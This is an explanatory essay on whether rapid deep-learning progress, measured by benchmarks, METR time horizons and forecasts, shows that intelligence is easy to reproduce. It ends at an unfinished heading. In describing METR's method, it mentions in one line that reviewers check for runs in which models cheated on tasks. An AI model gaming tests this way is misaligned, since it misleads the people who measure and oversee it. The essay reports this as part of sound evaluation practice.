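# What rapid deep-learning progress implies about how hard intelligence is to reproduce

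## What would it mean for intelligence to be hard to reproduce?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do intellectual work. The name comes from a proposal that the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1955 for a summer conference at Dartmouth College. The plan rested on the conjecture that learning and everything else that goes into intelligence could in theory be described so exactly that a machine could simulate it (quoted in McCarthy's obituary, Stanford News, 2011).

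That conjecture is about whether intelligence can be reproduced, not how hard it would be. Since 2012 one family of methods, deep learning, has gone from labelling photographs to proving results that mathematicians had left open for decades, and many people infer that intelligence is easier to reproduce than researchers used to think. Whether they are right depends partly on what "reproduce" and "hard" mean, and both words are easier to define with some idea of how the machines work.

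### Training a neural network

An algorithm is a procedure precise enough for a machine to follow. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the algorithm for the task itself, such as a set of rules for finding a face in a picture. In deep learning, the programmer writes a learning algorithm, which derives the rules for the task from examples.

What does the learning is an artificial neural network, a stack of layers of simple units known as neurons. Each unit takes the numbers coming from the layer below, multiplies each of them by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on (in one common design it passes on zero if the total is negative). "Deep" just means that there are many layers. Training goes like this:

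1. The weights start at random values, so the first outputs are worthless.
2. The network receives an example. For a language model this is a stretch of text with the next token (a word or piece of a word) hidden, and the output is a probability for each token that might come next.
3. A formula turns the gap between the output and the right answer into a single number, the error $L$.
4. Working back from the last layer to the first, the training program computes for each weight $w$ the slope $\partial L/\partial w$, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight rose slightly.
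5. Every weight moves a small step against its slope, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
6. The program goes back to step 2 with new examples, and keeps going for as long as the data and the budget last.

A neural network learns what to look for without being told. In image models, the first layers may come to respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine those into faces or objects (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). In their 2021 Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, three pioneers of the method, call it "very surprising" that something so conceptually simple works so well with large training sets and huge amounts of computation. The argument that intelligence is easy to reproduce more or less starts from this surprising success.

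The data are the examples a network learns from. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in object recognition trained on more than a million labelled images. Language models learn to predict the next word, which the text already contains, so they don't need labels and can train on far more data.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), that a training run uses. For a network with $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens a good rule of thumb is

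$$C \approx 6ND.$$

*ScAn-Bench* (2026) shows where the 6 comes from. Producing an output takes about two operations per weight per token (one multiplication and one addition), and computing the slopes takes about twice as many again, so the total is 2 + 4. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ in 2025, about seventeen times more, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the safety report. The count is the same on a slow chip as on a fast one, a point that *Retrieval Capabilities of Large Language Models Scale with Pretraining FLOPs* (2025) makes in favour of using it. It is therefore a poor guide to price, which depends very much on the chip. (Training isn't the only place where compute goes. Newer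 models also use a good deal of it while answering, because they write out intermediate steps first.)

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Benchmark scores are only a proxy for how useful a system is in practice, and the safety report describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release test results tend to overstate that usefulness.

### Reproducing, copying and explaining

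Reproducing intelligence here means building a machine that can do the intellectual work people do, whether or not it works like a brain. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) similarly defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, and thought AI researchers were free to use methods that aren't observed in people.

The usual comparison is with flight. *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, from Poole and Mackworth's 2023 textbook, describes two ways to understand it. One is to dissect birds, bats and insects, conclude that flying requires flapping wings with feathers or a membrane, and test the idea as Icarus did. The other is to look for the principles of flight and build things that embody them, even if those things resemble a bird in no other way. The second way gave us aeroplanes, which fly but copy hardly anything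 of the bird. Nobody can build a bird, but that is very little evidence of how hard it is to reproduce flight. In the same way, the brain's complexity doesn't by itself show that its work is hard to match.

Poole and Mackworth also acknowledge that birds are still much better than aeroplanes at flying through forests. Flight is a set of abilities, and aeroplanes have matched or beaten birds at some of them without reproducing others. If intelligence is also a set of abilities, a machine can be far ahead of people at one kind of thinking and behind a child at another, and it won't be obvious how much of intelligence anyone has reproduced.

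Explaining intelligence is a different project from reproducing it. Aeroplanes and aerodynamics developed together, but a technology and its theory don't always have to. McCarthy (2004), in slides for a talk, allowed that a system that learns or evolves "might achieve the human-level performance without the understanding". Something like this has happened with deep learning. Engineers can write down every step of the training procedure, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that the inner workings of the finished models remain poorly understood. So intelligence could be very hard to explain without being hard to reproduce.

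### Four measures of difficulty

Difficulty is a matter of cost, and there are at least four costs to count.

- **Distinct ideas:** the number of separate discoveries that a working system depends on.
- **Research effort:** the working years that people put into finding those ideas and getting them to work.
- **Compute:** the arithmetic operations needed.
- **Data:** the examples needed.

People who argue about whether intelligence is "hard" to reproduce often mean different things by it: how many ideas it requires, how much research it takes to find them, or how much compute it needs. An idea that takes one line to state may take decades to find, so intelligence could require only a few ideas and still demand an enormous research effort. The price of compute also falls over time, so a company may be able to pay for a training run that no government could have afforded the decade before,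 even if nobody has had a new idea about intelligence.

A method of general prediction can require very few ideas but an impossible amount of computing power. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) discusses an extreme case, a universal predictor. Roughly, it considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts whatever the weighted programs predict. Given unlimited data, it does at least as well as any other predictor that a computer could run, on any source of data. Its code fits easily in 100 lines of Python, but running it would take infinite computing power. A practical learning machine would have to use less, and this example doesn't show how much less, or how many extra ideas that would take.

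### A few principles, or a bag of tricks?

Two years before deep learning's ImageNet win, Salamon and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the long-term future of AI, asked how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as in physics, and how far they have to be a collection of special-case solutions. They called this the "intelligibility of intelligence."

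In their paper, McCarthy represents the physics end of the scale. He said human-level AI might require "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 ...", with the project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the remark to 1978. The numbers vary between accounts (The New York Times' *John McCarthy, Pioneer in Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 84* (2011) has 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of a Manhattan Project). The remark was obviously a joke, but it expresses a definite view of the difficulty. The physicists stand for ideas and the Manhattan Project for effort, and neither compute nor data appears. That omission reflected his views, since in 2007 he still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". In the 2004 slides he asks whether more of the same would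 be enough, such as computers a thousand times faster, more hand-written facts or bigger neural nets, and answers "No." In interview notes titled *AI: The Second Wave* (1987), he estimated that the new ideas would take between 5 and 500 years, pointing out that it had taken a century to get from Mendel to the genetic code. He gave the same range in 2004.

Salamon and colleagues put the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby at the other end of the scale. Cosmides and Tooby see the human mind as a "swiss army knife" of separate tools, each suited to a problem our ancestors faced. If they are right, and if machines need a similar set of tools, AI should progress one tool at a time.

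Their evidence on whether intelligence rests on general principles or special-case tuning is mixed. In favour of general principles, computers have simple designs but can do a vast range of tasks, and the universal predictor shows that at least one general learning method is simple, though useless in practice. The "no free lunch" theorems count against general principles. They show that no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible worlds, so a good learner must succeed by fitting the world it is in, and some of that fit may be special-case tuning. (This objection is weaker than it sounds, because we live in one world, and if many different tasks share its regularities, a single learner can exploit them all.) They read the evidence from evolution as favouring general principles on the whole. The evidence from human culture looks evenly split, since general ideas such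 as the scientific method and market economics made whole communities more capable, but so did specific ones such as potato farming, plastics and Arabic numerals. The history of AI up to 2010 also looks evenly split, with Bayesian networks, a general method for reasoning with probabilities, on one side and Google's PageRank, a special-purpose trick, on the other.

They conclude only that the evidence "weakly" suggests that intelligence is relatively intelligible, and they call that evidence extremely preliminary. Their caution seems about right for 2010, since two examples from AI's own record, one on each side, couldn't have supported a much stronger conclusion.

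Their scale leaves out a possibility that deep learning has since made important, which is that a simple recipe could produce a complicated product. The training loop above is short and general, and engineers use essentially the same loop for pictures, speech and text. It produces billions of weights that nobody can read. So the recipe belongs at the physics end, while the product may well be a Swiss army knife whose tools came from training rather than anyone's design. If so, people might need to find only a few ideas even though intelligence itself is a collection of special cases. The boldest version of this idea is the scaling hypothesis, which holds that simple networks and learning rules suffice for general intelligence given enough compute and varied data.

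### The inference and the replies to it

Written out in steps, the argument from the record of deep learning runs as follows:

1. Progress was fast.
2. It took few distinct ideas and little research effort.
3. What deep learning has reproduced so far is a large and representative part of intelligence.
4. The same means will carry on working.
5. So the rest of intelligence is not very hard to reproduce.

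The first four lines are premises and the fifth is the conclusion. Line 2 mentions only two of the four kinds of difficulty, so the conclusion doesn't cover the other two either. Someone could accept every premise and still hold that reproducing the rest of intelligence will take prohibitive amounts of compute or data.

Few people deny premise 1 outright. The usual objection is that if benchmark scores improve faster than practical usefulness, they make progress look faster than it was.

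Premise 2 faces two objections. One is that the ideas were many and the effort large, and outsiders underestimate both because they remember only a handful of famous papers. The other is that cheap compute took the place of ideas. McCarthy had already made this complaint about chess programs, which reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He reckoned that beating a world champion this way meant examining 200 million positions a second. On this view, a machine that matches people by brute force mostly shows what its designers haven't understood. That is a fair objection if the goal is to explain intelligence, but it counts against having reproduced intelligence only if the compute runs out.

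The main objection to premise 4 is that the same methods could keep working in principle but become unaffordable, if each further gain takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Bengio, Clare and colleagues consider it plausible that shortages of data or energy slow progress before 2030, and also plausible that progress speeds up sharply because AI begins to help with AI research. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton raised a separate doubt in 2021. They wrote of "fundamental deficiencies" that scaling alone could not overcome, and described deep learning as still in its infancy for tasks that need a deliberate sequence of steps. By early 2026 leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which depend almost entirely on such reasoning. That doesn't quite refute their claim, since part of the gain came from new techniques applied after the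 initial training, but it shows that a list of deficiencies can go out of date quickly.

The argument depends most on premise 3. Someone who fills in four-fifths of a crossword in ten minutes will usually need more than another three to finish, because people leave the hard clues till last. Critics suspect that AI has likewise reproduced the easy parts of intelligence first, and that there is a hidden difficulty which progress so far has not required solving and so does not reveal. A second objection to premise 3 is that language models learn from what people have written, so they may reproduce the results of human thinking without the ability that first produced them.

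The history of other sciences is relevant to whether the conclusion follows from the four premises, since a field can advance quickly for years and then stall on an unforeseen problem. One can also argue, without any of the four premises, that intelligence can't be all that hard to reproduce because blind evolution produced it in humans. The standard reply is that this argument suffers from an observation selection effect, because anyone able to consider the question must live somewhere that evolution produced such intelligence, however rarely that happens.

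## How fast has deep learning advanced since 2012, and who expected it?

In the ImageNet contest, which a deep network first won in 2012, programs sort photographs into a thousand categories and get five guesses at each. The 2010 winner missed with all five guesses on 28.2% of the pictures. The deep network of 2012 missed on 16.4%, about ten points better than the runner-up, and by 2015 the winner's error was down to 3.6%. A person who had practised on the categories managed 5.1%. (That is one person's score, and the categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so it's a slightly odd yardstick for human eyesight.)

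Deep learning then advanced in speech recognition and board games. In 2016 a Microsoft speech recogniser got 5.9% of the words wrong in recorded telephone conversations, the same error rate as professional transcribers. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. A few months earlier it had become the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board. DeepMind's researchers said people had thought this was at least a decade away.

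Each of those systems did one job. In 2020, the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Users could get it to attempt a new task by putting a few worked examples before the question, though it often did the task badly. It added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time and four-digit numbers about a quarter of the time.

### The mathematics of 2026

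Six years later, language models were solving famous open problems. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar prize. Only one of the seven had been solved before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the model proved that the equations can break down. According to Quanta Magazine, the prize version allows only smooth forces on the fluid, which rules out the awkward ones that mathematicians had sometimes used to make fluids behave abnormally.

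The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how the prime numbers are spread out. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a failed attempt by the company's model, Claude, to solve it. In the process, Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", which was a fair description of the August paper. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had been working with Claude, released a proof of the hypothesis.

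The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, records that within a day volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles, proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and passes several independent checkers. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot pass a false argument. Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s.

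One reaction collected in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with a batch of 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what a very good mathematician and a model can do together, while the less famous October batch is better evidence of what a model can do with little human guidance.

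### Measuring progress when the tests run out

Open problems are a poor measure of progress because each can be solved only once. Benchmarks can't measure it for long either, because they stop distinguishing good models from better ones once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that this tends to happen within one to three years, so no single benchmark could cover 2012 to 2026. Researchers have two main ways around this problem.

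One is to measure tasks by how long they take people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, does this with a time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes half the time. In outline, the method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* goes like this:

1. METR pays skilled programmers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a large set of tasks. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's length $t$.
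2. The model attempts each task six times, and a grading program marks the results. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated.
3. METR fits a curve for the chance of success against the length of the task, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve is a logistic one in the logarithm of task length:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $a$ reflects how capable the model is, and $b$ how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of success when $\log_2 t = a/b$. An 80% chance requires odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is always shorter. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. On this curve, each doubling of task length therefore divided GPT-5's odds of success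 by about 1.8.

On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a 2-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every 2-hour task.

METR's estimates over the years run as follows.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
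| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Best public model | March 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public model | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used new and harder tasks and put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. The increase from the first row to the last is nearly 50,000-fold, or between fifteen and sixteen doublings in under eight years. That averages one doubling every six months, so the pace has picked up. An earlier revision by METR (2026) also found a speed-up, with a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record and 131 days from 2023 on.

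The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. No variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The old task set was also running out of hard tasks by early 2026, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

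Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from measuring difficulty by human time. This doesn't explain the climb since then, because outside that range Fithian's curve of difficulty against the logarithm of human time is close to a straight line.

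The other way round saturation is to stitch many benchmarks together. Epoch's Capabilities Index does this with a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which resembles the statistics behind school examinations. Every model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$, every benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $s_b$, and the fit looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

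$$\text{score}_{m,b} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

The fit can compare an old model with a new one even if they share no test, as long as other models link the tests they took. For example, a middling model may have taken an easy test that the old model also took and a hard test that the new model also took. GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, links two tests in this way. In one of its settings, it scored 78% on a set of mock competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder collection, and that gap helps determine how far apart the two tests are on the scale.

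Epoch AI scaled its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

### What the two measures leave out

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. The people it times start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire, so an employee who already knows it would be faster. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. It found similar exponential trends in other domains, starting from very different levels.

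The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. It also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap between models' performance on tests and at work. Naam converted models' scores on Epoch's index into time horizons and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal research tasks. At 80% reliability, the converted horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. I wouldn't read much into the exact ratios, because the comparison relies on an extrapolation and the companies' tasks differ from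 METR's in several ways.

A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, though, which would take about a year and a half at the current pace. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolated horizon between June and October.

Epoch's index covers more subjects but shares the faults of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and a specialised model may score low despite excelling at its speciality. The fit also assumes that the index's points are equally spaced. Both measures show progress speeding up from about 2024, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark. When Epoch AI looked for the speed-up directly, it found it on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier.

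### Forecasts against outcomes

Several researchers and forecasters wrote down their expectations in advance. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest in which forecasters predicted benchmark scores. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, described month by month how AI might overtake people within a few years. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that year's time horizons, and in March she revisited her forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

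| Milestone | Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school essay that earns good marks | 2016 survey | 2026 | About 3 years early |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2016 survey | About 2022 | Late |
| Proving theorems fit for top journals | 2016 survey | About 2060 | More than 30 years early |
| 50% on MATH, a set of school competition problems | 2021 contest | 2025 | 2022, 3 years early |
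| 70% on pictures altered to fool a network | 2021 contest | Mid-2022 | 67%, slightly late |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 tournament | 2030 (experts), 2035 (superforecasters) | 2025, 5 and 10 years early |
| 85% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs | *AI 2027* | August 2025 | About 75%, late |
| 80% time horizon of 4 hours | *AI 2027* | End of 2025 | About 1 hour in February 2026, late |
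| 50% time horizon of 24 hours | Cotra | End of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November |

For the theorem entry, the survey described a machine that routinely proves publishable theorems and also chooses which ones to prove, but the 2026 results mostly answer questions that people had posed. Even so, machines proved publishable theorems decades before the typical respondent expected.

In 2021, the best model scored about 7% on the MATH benchmark. Forecasters expected the top score to reach about 13% a year later, but it reached 50%.

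People who expected very fast progress have made mistakes too. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that, and models reached 8 hours about six months later. *AI 2027* also looked too fast in 2025, but by November 2026 Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that events were several months ahead of it. This judgment relied on a METR estimate that AI was roughly doubling the speed of research at Anthropic.

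Cotra's forecasts show how a forecaster can overcorrect. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, Cotra called the January median forecast of 24 hours much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours by the end of the year. The November figure was 27 hours, much closer to 24 than to 100, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

Researchers' longer-range expectations changed little between 2016 and 2022, then shifted sharply. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2061. In a 2022 repeat, the date was 2060. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, it was 2047, thirteen years earlier, after a year that included the release of ChatGPT. However, these dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. For a question in the same survey about when machines could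 fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116. The two questions are nearly equivalent, yet their answers were 69 years apart, so the thirteen-year shift is not a precise measure of how much expectations changed.

### Why surprise bears on difficulty

Knowing that a tunnel advances twenty metres a day doesn't tell you how hard the rock is. You also need to know what rate engineers would expect from the same machine in granite and in chalk. Progress in AI works the same way. If $E$ is the view that intelligence is fairly easy to reproduce and $H$ the view that it is hard, the record changes the odds between them like this:

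$$\frac{P(E\mid \text{record})}{P(H\mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(E)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(\text{record}\mid E)}{P(\text{record}\mid H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record is if intelligence is easy than if it is hard. Its value depends on how fast people holding each view expected progress to be, as well as on how fast it was. Someone who thought in 2012 that intelligence was hard, and therefore didn't expect machines to prove major theorems until around 2060, has a good reason to change their mind now that it has happened, but someone who thought it was hard and expected those theorems by 2026 anyway has no reason to. Forecasts are valuable because they show what people's views implied before anyone could adjust them to fit the results.

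Surprise can also come from forecasters misjudging their own field. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. No computer beat the reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997. Researchers grew cautious after decades of such disappointments, and some of the surprise since 2012 may simply reflect excessive caution.

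Nearly all the milestones that AI reached earlier than forecast involve text, code or mathematics, while those involving laundry and doctored pictures took longer than forecast, so the record gives much less reason to revise estimates of how hard it is to handle physical objects. A forecaster can also judge the difficulty correctly but underestimate the budget. A researcher who predicted in 2016 that AI would prove publishable theorems in 2060 may have thought this required several new ideas, or may not have imagined companies spending billions of dollars on training. Reaching the milestone early shows that intelligence needs fewer new ideas than the researcher thought only if the mistake was about ideas rather than money.

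## Did the advance need many ideas or a few?

In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project tried to work out how many more ideas AI needed before it could be as disruptive as the industrial revolution. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) separates intellectual functions, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the algorithms that carry them out. The open question was how many different algorithms it would take to cover all the functions.

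Many of the people Karnofsky talked to assumed the advance would need many ideas. On this view, a machine scientist might need one algorithm for reading the literature, a fundamentally different one for noticing which questions matter, and others for designing experiments, handling equipment and writing up. Other people expected a few general approaches to cover most of this, in line with a hunch that the brain reuses a small set of algorithms with slight changes. Karnofsky thought either view was compatible with what people knew about brains and AI. Most progress in AI up to then had come from specialised methods, but deep learning was beginning to look general.

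Karnofsky called it "a live possibility" that deep learning plus perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope would be enough for better-than-human performance in a large number of fields. He put the chance of AI that disruptive within twenty years at 10% or more, and he relied heavily on three fairly junior researchers who were also friends, Dario Amodei (now head of Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they were drawing up a list of AI's core unsolved problems. The list didn't look especially long, and many of the problems seemed likely to share solutions. But Karnofsky thought some might prove very hard and slow everything down, for example unsupervised learning, which means learning from unlabelled data.

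### What came after 2016

Among later developments, the strongest candidates for the breakthroughs he had in mind are the transformer, pretraining on text, and reinforcement learning of step-by-step reasoning.

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. It is a network design in which each token of a text can draw directly on the others. For every token $i$ the network computes three lists of numbers, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and then mixes the values:

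$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of each query and key. The better token $i$'s query matches token $j$'s key, the larger the share $a_{ij}$ of token $j$'s value in the mix. In "Maria lost her keys", for example, the word "her" can take most of its information from "Maria". Researchers call this attention. Earlier language networks read one token at a time and carried a running summary forward. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits chips that do many multiplications in parallel. According to VentureBeat (2018), the transformer beat the best translation systems while needing less computation to train.

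In pretraining, a network learns to predict text from a huge amount of unlabelled writing before anyone applies it to a particular task. Google released BERT, a pretrained transformer, in November 2018. A developer could adapt it to a new language task in half an hour on one of Google's chips and have a leading model for that task. The same kind of training gave GPT-3 its ability to pick up tasks from a few examples, though nobody had designed that ability in. Pretraining of this kind is unsupervised learning, the problem Karnofsky had worried might hold up progress.

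Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour more likely. When it is used to train step-by-step reasoning, the model writes out its working on problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the working that led to right answers more likely. In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton complained to VentureBeat that the reward signal in reinforcement learning was "wimpy", because it provided a single number every so often for adjusting millions or trillions of weights. He wanted "better insights" instead of more computation, and suggested a hierarchy of modules that set goals for one another.

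Pretraining turned out to be a simpler way around the problem, because a pretrained model already gets some answers right. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a batch of a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of containing at least one success to reward. If one in a billion succeeds, there is almost never a success to learn from. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described this loop of attempts and rewards before it became standard, in *Will scaling work?* (2023), a debate between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic. Believer expects the success rate to climb from 1% to 10% and then 90%, after which training moves on to longer tasks. Skeptic replies that nobody has shown that reinforcement learning can add to a model's underlying abilities rather than bring out those it already has.

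### How to count them

That makes three breakthroughs, the top of Karnofsky's range. But the count depends heavily on what qualifies as a breakthrough, since each of the three had obvious precursors.

| Development | Already around in 2016 | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention, as an addition to other networks | Attention as the main way of connecting tokens, with parallel training |
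| Pretraining on text | Language models and learned word representations | One model that learns from raw text and then does many tasks |
| Reinforcement learning of reasoning | Reinforcement learning for Atari games and Go | Rewards for written working that reaches a checkable answer |

Karnofsky's post, written a year before the transformer, already lists attention models among deep learning's recent successes. It also specifies breakthroughs "comparable in scope and generality to deep learning". Probably none of the three meets that standard, because all of them are ways of doing deep learning, so the count could be zero on a strict reading.

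The count could easily be higher. Leading models have also relied on training from human ratings, better formulas for balancing model size against data, and "mixtures of experts", in which only a few parts of the network run for each token. Including the refinements that keep very deep networks trainable brings the total to more than a dozen.

A better way to measure the difficulty is to ask which ideas progress required. If researchers would have made similar progress without the transformer, then the transformer, however useful, is weak evidence about how many discoveries intelligence requires. Pretraining looks harder to replace, since it supplies the general knowledge and the occasional right answers that all later stages build on. Reinforcement learning of reasoning is harder to judge because, as Patel's Skeptic pointed out, it may mostly bring out what the model learned in pretraining.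 If so, it is a smaller idea than the leap in mathematics would suggest.

### The case for a few ideas

The computer scientist Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over seventy years of AI research, the methods that won "by a large margin" were general ones that could use more computation. Researchers tend to work as though their computing power were fixed, so they build in what people know about the task. This helps for a while, but then computation gets much cheaper and a simpler method overtakes theirs.

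The program that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. McCarthy complained that it substituted computation for an understanding that was still missing. Sutton later used the same event as an example, and concluded that the understanding hadn't been necessary. His reading of chess seems right if the goal is to reproduce intelligence rather than explain it.

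The essayist Gwern Branwen applied the same thought to language. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) pointed out that GPT-3 used a two-year-old design and was trained in about the crudest way available, yet still gained abilities that people believed would need complicated architectures. Gwern had expected the returns from scaling to diminish at around GPT-3's size, but they hadn't.

The essay also offers a mechanism. A large network contains many possible ways of fitting the data, and those that memorise are the quickest to learn. For example, there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and 81 million pairs of four-digit ones, so a table of sums grows about a hundredfold with each extra digit, while the procedure for adding stays about the same size. Memorising a few sums is easier than learning the procedure, but with enough data the table becomes so large that adding is the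 easiest way left to predict the text. GPT-3 did much worse on four-digit sums than on three-digit ones, which suggests that it had only partly learned the procedure. If Gwern is right, training can produce ideas that researchers would otherwise have had to supply by hand.

GPT-3 could write passable stories and working code but failed at long division, which most people would have ranked as much easier. It spends a fixed number of operations on each token, whatever the question, so for any such network there is some division too long to finish without writing out intermediate steps. It is surprising that such limited machinery captured as much as it did. The limit was also easy to lift. A model that writes down intermediate steps can use as many operations as it has room to write, and at first users could get this just by asking for the steps.

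Patel's Believer argues that the basic design of a language model takes only "a few hundred lines of Python code", and that only a shortage of text might keep a much larger version from matching a person. Patel was less sure, and gave 70% odds that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware together would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040, and 30% odds that Skeptic was right.

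### Do several designs work equally well?

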